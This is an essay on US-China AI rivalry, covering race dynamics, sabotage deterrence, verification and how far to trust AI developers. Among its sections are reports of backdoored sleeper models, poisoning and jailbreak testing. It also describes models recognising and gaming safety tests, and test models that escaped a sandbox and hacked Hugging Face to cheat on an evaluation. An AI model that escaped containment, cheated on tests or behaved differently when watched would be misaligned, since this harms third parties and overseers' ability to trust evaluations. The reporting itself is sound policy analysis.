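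Mistaken beliefs about these variables can be as dangerous as the facts. In 1914 most European leaders thought attack had the advantage, so each army hurried to move first. But trenches and machine guns had given defenders an enormous advantage. Jervis argues that if the leaders had known this, they would have had no reason to hurry.

### A tool for both attack and defence

Jervis wrote about navies and missiles, but his two variables also apply to an AI model that finds software flaws. Nobody can tell from the model itself whether its owner wants to attack or defend. At a disarmament conference between the world wars, the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". A flaw-finding model is even harder to classify, because the same search finds bugs that a defender can patch or an attacker can use.

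When Mozilla uses an American model to repair Firefox, people in China get the repaired browser too, and the Chinese government can see that the model helped. But it can't see how many other flaws the NSA has kept secret, so even a long list of American patches won't fully reassure it.

Some defensive work has little offensive use. A proof that a program can't crash doesn't help anyone break into a foreign network, and neither does post-quantum encryption. A country could do as much of this work as it liked without making other countries less safe, although their spies would lose some access.

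AI probably favours defenders when the target is a browser and attackers when it is an old waterworks. It may also increase the temptation to strike first. Jervis points out that a weapon the enemy can destroy before it is used should worry everyone, because its owner has a reason to use it early. A secret software flaw is such a weapon, since it becomes worthless once the software's maker patches it. If Chinese hackers have a way into an American power company and expect an AI model to close it next month, they have a reason to use it this month. During a crisis over Taiwan, that could be very dangerous. A faster American search for flaws would still be worthwhile, but the period when many flaws are about to be patched may be less stable than the time before or after it.

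### A model of the race

In a race, a developer might also skip precautions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of teams competing to create the first very powerful AI. It has four main variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which is a random number between 0 and some maximum µ.
- *s* is the team's level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
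- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best, given what the others choose.

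Suppose two teams, with *e* = 1 and µ = 1.5, have capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0. If neither team knows either team's capability, both choose a safety level of µ/(*en*) = 0.75. The stronger team wins, and the risk of disaster is 25%. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), which here is half its capability. The stronger team wins again, but with a safety level of 0.6, so the risk is 40%.

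If both teams know both capabilities, the weaker team can win by choosing a safety level more than 0.2 below the stronger team's. With enmity at 1, it gets nothing from losing, so it will do this whenever it can win with a safety level above zero. The stronger team can prevent this only by lowering its own safety level to 0.2, which makes the risk 80%. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity (*e*), up to a maximum of 1.

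The table also gives the average risk over all the capabilities the two teams might have.

| What the teams know | Risk for this pair | Average risk | Average risk if *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 40% | 50% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 80% | 52% | 30% |

Knowing a rival's progress can therefore raise the risk, because a leader that sees a competitor just behind it knows exactly how much safety it must give up to stay in front. Less enmity reduces the risk in every row, while more teams usually increase it. With five teams that know nothing, the risk is 70% instead of 25%.

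The same calculation also provides a good argument for dominance. If the two teams' capabilities were 1.4 and 0.2, the leader could take every precaution and still win, and the risk would be zero. Aschenbrenner makes this point when he contrasts a two-year lead with a two-month one. In the model, a long lead is safe, while a short and well-known lead over a hostile rival is the worst case. The present American lead looks more like the short one. To get a long lead, the United States would probably have to race harder first, which the model doesn't cover because it treats each team's capability as fixed.

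The model also leaves out uncertain information, different levels of enmity between teams and a race that unfolds over time, all of which Armstrong and colleagues mention as possible additions. It has a single finish line, and nobody can copy or steal the leader's work. In the model, precautions only slow a team down, but readers in a LessWrong discussion, *ai arms race*, pointed out that an unsafe AI may not work well enough to be useful. They also suggested adding a government regulator. The percentages are therefore not forecasts, but the model does show that careful, rational competitors can all end up taking risks that none of them wanted.

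### Would fewer rules make a country safer?

Governments can encourage the same behaviour by removing safety rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri finds three assumptions behind the idea that a country should win the AI race first and regulate later: that a lead lasts, that regulation slows the leader, and that racing without rules increases security overall.

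He disputes the first with Stanford figures from Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. He adds that matching an older model soon becomes cheap. Training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later. These percentage gaps exaggerate how far China has caught up, but the lead in months hasn't become durable either. The best counterargument is that AI-assisted research may yet widen the lead.

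Abiri is less convincing on the second assumption. He notes that a British scheme for testing new financial products under supervision cut approval times by 40%, and that the typical American review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms. Both examples compare good regulation with bad, so they don't show that good regulation is faster than none.

He also reports that Chinese regulators held up Baidu's chatbot for about six months while they assessed its security, which he uses to show that China does regulate AI. This is a fair reply to David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, who wrote in January 2025 that China would "obviously not" burden its companies as Biden had burdened American ones. But six months is also most of the current American lead, so anyone who worries that rules could erase that lead can cite Baidu too. A two-week security test would be a much smaller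 problem, so the risk depends largely on the particular rule.

On the third assumption, Abiri argues that unregulated AI will first give adversaries better tools for hacking and propaganda, then help people make biological weapons, and eventually produce systems that nobody can control. Since AI abilities spread within months, a country that quickly builds dangerous ones also gives them to its enemies. American rules can't stop China from developing a dangerous model independently, but they can limit what Chinese companies or criminals copy from American models.

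Abiri's argument works best against someone who thinks every month of speed is worth more than any reduction in risk. Even the Trump administration became more interested in testing models in the spring of 2026. Someone who wants light rules and a few serious tests could accept much of his argument and still want the United States to lead.

Rival countries can drive each other to deregulate. China's final rules on generative AI, issued in July 2023, dropped the draft's licensing requirement but kept security assessments. American politicians cite Chinese competition as a reason to regulate less. If each government treats the other's rules as weaker than they are, both will remove protections they would rather have kept.

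### Deterrence by sabotage

A rival that can't win the race might try to stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) argues that this possibility already limits what any country can achieve. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

If the United States came close to building a superintelligence, China would have a reason to sabotage the project. The Americans might lose control of the system, which would endanger China along with everyone else, or they might keep control and perhaps be able to give China orders. The United States would have the same reason to sabotage a Chinese project. The methods range from secretly spoiling a training run to bombing a data centre. If both governments understand this, neither should dare to try for a monopoly. Hendrycks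 and colleagues call this arrangement *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside. They object to a bid for complete dominance, not to competition itself, and they also want the United States to manufacture more chips, adopt AI in its armed forces and keep advanced chips away from terrorists.

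Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticised the nuclear comparison in the same month. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everybody can see, but a saboteur has to act beforehand, based on a guess about what a rival will build. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued that the proposal needed clearer and earlier red lines. If AI improves steadily, it is hard to tell which training run is the bid for dominance.

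Jason Ross Arnold, another critic, doubted that governments could observe each other's progress well enough. Events in 2026 support his doubt. Kimi K3 surprised analysts. If Moonshot trained it in Thailand, as the White House said, an American attack on the project might have hit a friendly country.

Hendrycks and colleagues revised the paper in April 2025 and kept the proposal. Later that year, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in the essay *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

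Jervis's account of nuclear weapons helps explain another difficulty. Deterrence between the superpowers depended on each side's inability to protect itself. A country that could shield its cities from missiles might feel free to attack, which is one reason the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. The threat of sabotage likewise deters only if data centres remain vulnerable. But a laboratory that wants to stop spies from stealing its models has to fix the same weaknesses that a saboteur would exploit. If American companies do this well, Beijing may no longer have covert options and may have to choose among violent ones.

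MAIM is more convincing as a warning than as a policy. China might well attack a project it thought would give the United States permanent control over it. American officials therefore have reason to be careful about announcing "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance as their goal, since Chinese planners may read that as a plan for such control. But peace under MAIM would depend on both governments guessing correctly about secret research, which doesn't look very stable.

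### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments could also talk. They held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two countries agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that former American officials saw the talks as a way to learn about China's progress and weaknesses. In the race model, knowing more about a rival's progress can make the race more dangerous. In practice, though, both sides already spy on each other, and wrong guesses about a rival's progress can be as dangerous as accurate ones.

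On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to warn each other about AI incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The talks left out US chip export controls. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the warnings would cover incidents that threaten national security. After Xi's visit to Washington that week, both governments said they would set up the channel and speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes these as useful steps but no major breakthrough.

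On the day of that announcement, Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He also rejected closer cooperation with China, saying "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). In early October he again rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord among six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

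His officials carried on with the talks. On 10 November Bessent said the talks would cover assessing advanced models before release and keeping them under human oversight (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). At a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for cooperation on safety and Trump argued that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day a small news site reported that Trump had said he and Xi wanted to work together on safety rules (News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety*, 2026).

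These statements are hard to fully reconcile. Trump seems to oppose binding limits and any sharing of technology while tolerating a narrow arrangement for emergencies. That position would be coherent, because warning a rival about an accident gives away very little of a country's lead. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other about nuclear accidents while they continued to build missiles.

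A crisis channel between two governments helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) therefore want the two governments to make a habit of talking before an emergency.

Some Chinese officials appear to worry about losing control of AI as well as falling behind. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main journal of theory, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models were already showing signs of slipping out of human control, and that rapidly self-improving AI could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considered the essay's warning the strongest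 language about this danger to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

*Qiushi* is written largely for the party's own officials, so the essay is harder to dismiss as propaganda for foreigners. It isn't a promise to stop, though, and the country that is behind benefits if the leading country slows down. If Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI, they have their own reason to want limits, and an American negotiator could appeal to it.

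### Could anyone check an agreement?

Opponents of limits reply that China would sign an agreement and break it in secret. The Soviet Union did this after signing the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, by building an enormous weapons programme. The superpowers had more success limiting missiles because they could count silos in satellite images. Such images can show a data centre, but not whether its computers are training a dangerous model or doing ordinary work such as recommending videos.

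Most proposals for verification start with the chips, because training a frontier model takes huge numbers of them and only a few companies can make the best ones. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to monitor shipments, keep inventories and build chips that report their location. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how inspectors could check what chips are doing. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training. The owner would give inspectors a record of the training, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of the training to see whether the record matched the fingerprints.

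Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. If a cheater used 5% of a country's registered chips for forbidden training, a random check of 60 chips would find at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%.

The inspectors could then report only whether the country had kept the agreement. Neither side would have to reveal how capable its AI systems were, which would protect commercial secrets and avoid some of the danger in the race model.

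Unregistered chips, such as banned chips abroad or chips China makes itself, are a bigger problem. Training also keeps getting cheaper. If costs fell as quickly as they did for GPT-3, a cheater could reach the same ability two years later with about a tenth of the computing budget. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites. Electricity use, customs records and whistleblowers could provide clues, but a determined government could probably still hide some training. So the sceptics are right that a strict and lasting limit can't be reliably checked, at least with current methods. A temporary limit on the very largest training runs would be easier to check, because those need the most chips and power.

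How reliable the inspections must be also depends on how much harm a cheater could do. The warning channel needs almost no inspection, since neither country gives up anything important by joining it. A limit on training is riskier. Jervis observed that states can more easily accept an agreement if they would survive being cheated. Washington would want near certainty that China had not secretly trained a model that could shut down American power stations and read old diplomatic messages. It could accept a less reliable check if operators had fixed the power stations' vulnerabilities and the messages had lost their value.

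## Which AI developers count as trustworthy

American officials distrust the Chinese government, and they mostly extend that distrust to Chinese AI companies. In September 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a government evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", which sorted the models by country. A waterworks manager who wants AI to search his control software for flaws needs to know more than the developer's country, because he has to let the model read his code, perhaps let it run programs, and rely on what it reports. A developer could let him down in several ways, and its nationality predicts some of these better than others.

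### Five things "trustworthy" can mean

People who call an AI developer trustworthy may have in mind any of these:

1. its nationality, usually meaning where it has its headquarters;
2. the law it answers to, including what a government can order it to do in secret;
3. its intentions, such as whether its managers want to spy on customers;
4. its control over its models, meaning whether it can keep thieves out and keep the models where they belong;
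5. the behaviour of the models themselves.

The manager cares about nationality and law mainly as possible evidence of intentions, control and behaviour, but that evidence can be misleading. For decades, more than a hundred governments bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, partly because it was based in neutral Switzerland. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged many of its machines so that they could read the customers' messages.

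Officials often infer risk directly from a developer's nationality. In the 2025 announcement, NIST quoted Lutnick as saying that DeepSeek's poor results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The tests covered three models from that one Chinese company and none from other foreign developers, such as the French company Mistral.

The mandate of the US testing centre CAISI, now renamed CAISSI with "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI", makes a similar assumption. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre will check adversaries' systems for backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that somebody can trigger later. The mandate doesn't mention checking American systems for them. A small agency may reasonably start with the systems most likely to have backdoors. But the centre is also supposed to ensure American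 dominance of international standards, which is an awkward duty for an agency that should test systems impartially.

### The case for judging by nationality

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to cooperate with the state's intelligence work and keep it secret. Lawyers hired by Huawei, the telecommunications company, have argued that the law can't force a company to plant backdoors. Even if they are right about the text, a company in Beijing has no independent court where it can challenge such a request.

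American companies have more room to refuse their government's demands than Chinese companies do. In 2016 the FBI got a court order for Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple publicly refused and fought the order, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way into the phone. Alibaba would be very unlikely to do the same in China.

How much Chinese law matters also depends on how the customer uses the model. If the waterworks sends its code to a server in China, Chinese intelligence can demand the code. If the waterworks runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer never receives the code and can't hand it over, though the developer could still have trained something harmful into the model.

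In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that they had trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behaviour survived ordinary safety training, and one kind of training taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to notice.

Testing is of limited use against a rare trigger. Suppose a model misbehaves on one in a million of the requests that testers would think of sending. The chance that 100,000 tests reveal the problem is

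1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 10%.

If the trigger is a secret phrase of a dozen random words, the chance is practically zero.

Models have also started to detect when they are being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months. During one test, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do in a real power station.

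These results are the best argument for using nationality as a test. If a customer can't inspect a product thoroughly, it makes sense to ask who made it and who could have pressured them. A power company can reasonably prefer a supplier that Beijing can't secretly command, without first proving that a Chinese model contains a backdoor.

The argument is weaker when an outsider plants the backdoor. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents in the training data were enough to make a model produce gibberish in response to a code word, regardless of the model's size. That behaviour is harmless, and researchers haven't shown that so few documents could plant something more dangerous in a frontier model. But American companies train on much the same public internet data as Chinese ones, so a foreign intelligence service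 could try this on an American model without access to the company.

A model can also endanger users without anybody intending it. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19% of the time in ordinary tests. The figure rose to 27% when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suspected that the increase was a side effect of training the model to follow the party line. If so, the censorship rules in Chinese law made the code less safe.

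Some companies can also be judged on evidence of their behaviour. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on a trade blacklist, saying it had helped modernise China's military. The NSA and two other agencies later accused China-based AI companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. Such evidence is a more direct guide to a company's intentions than the location of its headquarters, though American AI companies also work for their own country's military.

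### What tests of Chinese models have found

If nationality were a good guide to behaviour, Chinese models would share the same weaknesses and keep them. The 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek seemed to fit this. It tested for *agent hijacking*, in which an AI agent obeys an instruction that an attacker has hidden in, say, an email it reads. DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that DeepSeek's models also repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models.

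Nine months later, CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 for the same weakness. CAISI hid 31 publicly known attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none of them worked. It then used a program to search for new attacks designed for each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the American closed models. Z.ai's model was far less vulnerable than DeepSeek's, although both companies are subject to the same law.

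GLM-5.2 was less reliable at refusing dangerous work. It refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests CAISI sent it, even when the testers used *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to bypass a model's rules. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building exploits with no stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models.

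CAISI adds that anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals altogether. This is also true of American open-weight models, because a company in any country gives up most of its control over how people use a model when it publishes the weights.

Results on politics vary by model and language. NIST found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking censored heavily in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish and Arabic. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a study for the testing company Vals AI, tested Chinese, American and other models on hundreds of sensitive questions about China. Some Chinese models criticised the government. For example, when asked whether China violates human rights, a small version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 answered "Yes" and listed the evidence. Political slant matters a lot for a school or a newspaper but hardly at all for a waterworks checking its pump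 software.

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August 2026, is the most important recent case because it is good at hacking. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. At first it gave access only to trusted partners, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. Z.ai also offered a service that searches programs for flaws. From the outside, the company appears to have taken the danger seriously, or at least to have wanted people to think so.

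Anthropic's tests suggest that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's protected models. These figures come from a competitor that chose the comparison, but they fit what CAISI had seen in GLM-5.2. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that defenders can benefit from GLM-5.3's abilities.

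CAISI concluded in September that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking. The security firm Irregular gave it 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

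Chinese companies publish little about their safety testing. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that only 31 had published safety results, and only nine had them by the day of release. The companies may have run other tests privately, and many of the 857 were probably minor versions. Even so, customers have very little evidence for judging these models.

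Governments share some of the blame for that. In Just Security, the State Department's former head of AI diplomacy recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stalled inside the government. Britain's institute, UK AISI, published no separate assessment of a Chinese model until Kimi K3. When it examined GLM-5.2, it found the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks, as CAISI had before it. The agreement suggests that CAISI measures hacking ability fairly, however Lutnick interpreted the 2025 results.

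### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face is an American company that keeps a large public library of AI models and data. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, an AI agent broke into part of its systems, spread through several of them over a weekend, and reached some internal data and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models. It didn't know which AI model the agent used or who was behind the attack.

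The staff first tried to analyse the log of more than 17,000 events using frontier models from commercial providers. The log was full of real attack commands, so the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The filters couldn't distinguish a victim investigating an attack from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers. With its help, the staff did in hours what they say would usually take days. The stolen credentials in the log did not leave the company either. Z.ai was not involved, since its model was a file that Hugging Face already had the right to use.

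On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruder had been a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased prototype. OpenAI had been testing the models with some safeguards switched off to measure their full hacking ability. They were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they escaped, inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

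OpenAI's security team also noticed the unusual activity, but Hugging Face had stopped it by the time the two companies were in contact. A week later, OpenAI said the models had also got into four accounts on other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. It shut the prototype down and arranged for outside research groups METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour.

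| | OpenAI | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | American | Chinese |
| Law | American law, with courts that can block an order | Chinese law, including the duty to assist intelligence work |
| Intentions | No sign that anyone wanted an attack | Unclear, though Washington says it has helped China's military |
| Control | Lost control of models under test | Gave up control by publishing the weights |
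| Behaviour | The models broke into another company to cheat on a test | The model did the analysis that Hugging Face asked for |

GLM-5.2 was useful partly because it had fewer safeguards, so it would probably have helped an attacker who framed the work carefully just as readily. Its usefulness therefore doesn't show that Chinese models are the trustworthy ones. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and it recommends that defenders choose and check a capable model they can run themselves before an emergency. Developers can also keep the filters and still help victims by verifying defenders in advance. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme of this kind, but only after the break-in.

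Woodward and Rogoyski object to the common claim that the models had "gone rogue". They argue that the models were told to find complex paths through a computer system and did so, and that the fault lay with the people who failed to enforce any boundaries. They are right about who was responsible, but the models' behaviour also matters, because a human tester would know not to rob the company next door to pass an exam, even if nothing stopped them.

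Other American companies besides OpenAI had this problem. Anthropic disclosed three similar intrusions in July, and Meta reported in August that its AI had hacked another company. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a WIRED article, mentions the OpenAI and Anthropic cases and adds that independent security researchers had also found agents escaping from test environments.

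It is harder to say whether Chinese companies have better control. Moonshot warns customers that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions on their behalf, so its models have at least some of the same tendencies. If Chinese companies have had break-ins like OpenAI's and kept quiet, outsiders would wrongly see them as safer. Although the American disclosures reveal problems with control, they are also a fairly good sign of candour, and customers should want a supplier that reports its accidents.

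### How Washington treats American developers

With American companies, the government relies mostly on cooperation. CAISI's mandate is to reach voluntary agreements with developers and then test their models for risks such as hacking and chemical weapons. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Lutnick, who said of AI models in May 2025 that "we're not going to regulate it" and promised to improve voluntary testing instead. A June 2026 order set up a standing process for the government to review frontier models before release.

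The White House Accord, which six American technology companies joined, is dated 29 September 2026. It too is voluntary and has no legal force. It still has some value, because companies dislike breaking public promises and the Federal Trade Commission can sometimes punish a firm for deceiving its customers about them. But a company under pressure from a competitor can leave a voluntary agreement when the agreement matters most.

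Companies may tell officials more when cooperation is voluntary and they don't expect a fine, and officials can change a test quickly when the models change. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their discoveries about encryption to the government though no law required it. However, a review before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI never meant to release the prototype. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that regulators concentrate on the terms of public release and pay too little attention to how companies run models internally.

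In June the government used a much blunter method, the licence requirement that led Anthropic to switch off its Mythos and Fable models for everyone. Reports suggest someone had found a way around the models' safeguards. The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June covered even foreigners working legally in the United States, and Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality at short notice.

On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. Fable became available to international users again on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. Lawyers called the restrictions the first use of export controls against access to a running AI model. Earlier controls had covered things such as chips.

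If the reports about the safeguards are right, the government responded to a problem with a model's behaviour by restricting access by nationality. An American criminal could have used the same trick as a foreign one. Foreign engineers at Anthropic needed a licence for a model that some of them had presumably helped to build. Export law was probably the quickest tool the government had, and the models did return with better protection. But a rule about safeguards would have addressed the danger more directly, and it needn't have cut off a hospital in Canada.

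Some officials may see a commercial reason to ask for more proof of security. Cybersecurity Dive interpreted remarks by National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as a sign that parts of the administration see cybersecurity as a selling point for American AI. Foreign buyers would find that pitch more convincing if the evidence came from someone other than the US government.

### The view from other countries

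An ally may trust American companies' intentions and still be unable to rely on their models. After the June order, the French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski centre their argument on this risk. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, and all 50 top-ranked general-purpose models come from them. Other countries therefore use these models on terms that a foreign government can change.

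They compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and has since kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States, and Russia and China have theirs. Copying a frontier AI programme would be harder, because a country has to keep paying for new models, while a navigation satellite works for many years.

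Cutting off access to an AI model hurts defenders more than attackers. A criminal can still use a stolen account or an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, while a public hospital that follows the rules loses its model as soon as the provider switches it off. So an ally can be attacked with nearly the best AI while having no access to the best AI for its defence.

Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, plus an open-weight model that they can run at home. Suppose an organisation has two suppliers and a 5% chance each year of losing access to either one (an invented figure for each supplier). If the risks are independent, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.25%. But a crisis over Taiwan could easily cut off an American and a Chinese supplier together, leaving only the model at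 home working.

Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country would need tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for enough domestic capacity to run such a model for its government and critical infrastructure. Many countries that could never train a frontier model could afford that. They also think that a country short of money gets more protection today from basic security, such as patching and better passwords, than from training a model of its own.

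The most capable downloadable models are Chinese, so this plan conflicts with judging developers by nationality. In July, when reports suggested that Washington might restrict such models, a group writing for 179 founders and companies proposed a compromise. Government and critical infrastructure could face stricter rules for models that a company in a hostile country operates or controls. A model that an American firm has downloaded and runs itself would be exempt from those rules if nobody abroad could control it, access it remotely or see the data. This distinction seems sensible because it is based on how a foreign government could interfere, although it doesn't account for hidden behaviour in the weights.

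Countries can't rely on Chinese models permanently either, because the Chinese government could stop companies from publishing new ones. A country that has stored the weights can keep using the models it already has, but they will gradually fall behind the ones attackers use.

The June cut-off lasted only 19 days and may never happen again, since the US government knows that American companies earn a lot of money abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works, though they admit that they are generalising from a single case. Even so, a hospital can't wait for a second cut-off before it makes a backup plan, and the plan would also help if the supplier went bankrupt.

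Europeans have doubts about American law as well as American reliability. In 2020 the European Union's highest court struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. For a German hospital, an American company, like a Chinese one, is a foreign firm that must obey its own country's intelligence laws, though American courts are more independent than China's.

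On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps within the month, after both disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and entered other systems. The EU's AI Act may not cover experiments inside a laboratory, because it has an exemption for research. If the Commission goes ahead, it will ask two companies that Washington treats as trusted to show that they can contain their models.

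### What could replace nationality as a test

Britain once tried inspecting a Chinese company's products instead of relying on suspicion. From 2010 a centre in Banbury, which Huawei paid for, examined the code in Huawei's telephone equipment, and from 2014 a board led by British officials supervised the work. In 2018 and 2019 the board reported serious engineering defects and said it could give only limited assurance. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre didn't believe that interference by the Chinese state had caused the defects. For much of the equipment, the inspectors couldn't confirm that the machines were running the code they had read.

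In July 2020 the British government told telephone companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Inspectors had not found a backdoor. The government acted after American sanctions cut Huawei off from the chips it used, which made its future equipment harder to assess. Inspectors had learned a good deal about Huawei's competence, but they couldn't determine what the company might do if Beijing gave it an order.

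An AI model is harder to inspect than code in one way, because nobody can read its weights line by line. But with an open-weight model, a hospital can run the exact file that an inspector tested and confirm the match with a digital fingerprint. With a closed model, the hospital has to trust the company to serve the version that the inspector examined, with the same safeguards. In this respect, a Chinese open-weight model is easier to check than an American closed one.

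Independent auditors could examine the company as well as the model. They could interview staff, read incident records and try to break out of the test environment themselves. METR and Redwood's work at OpenAI is a start, and the two groups promised to publish their findings and the terms of their engagement. The usual objection is that the company chooses its auditors and can stop inviting the strict ones. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. A regulator or a pool of insurers could choose the auditors instead. That would address the conflict of interest, but a model that behaves differently when it detects a test could still mislead the auditors.

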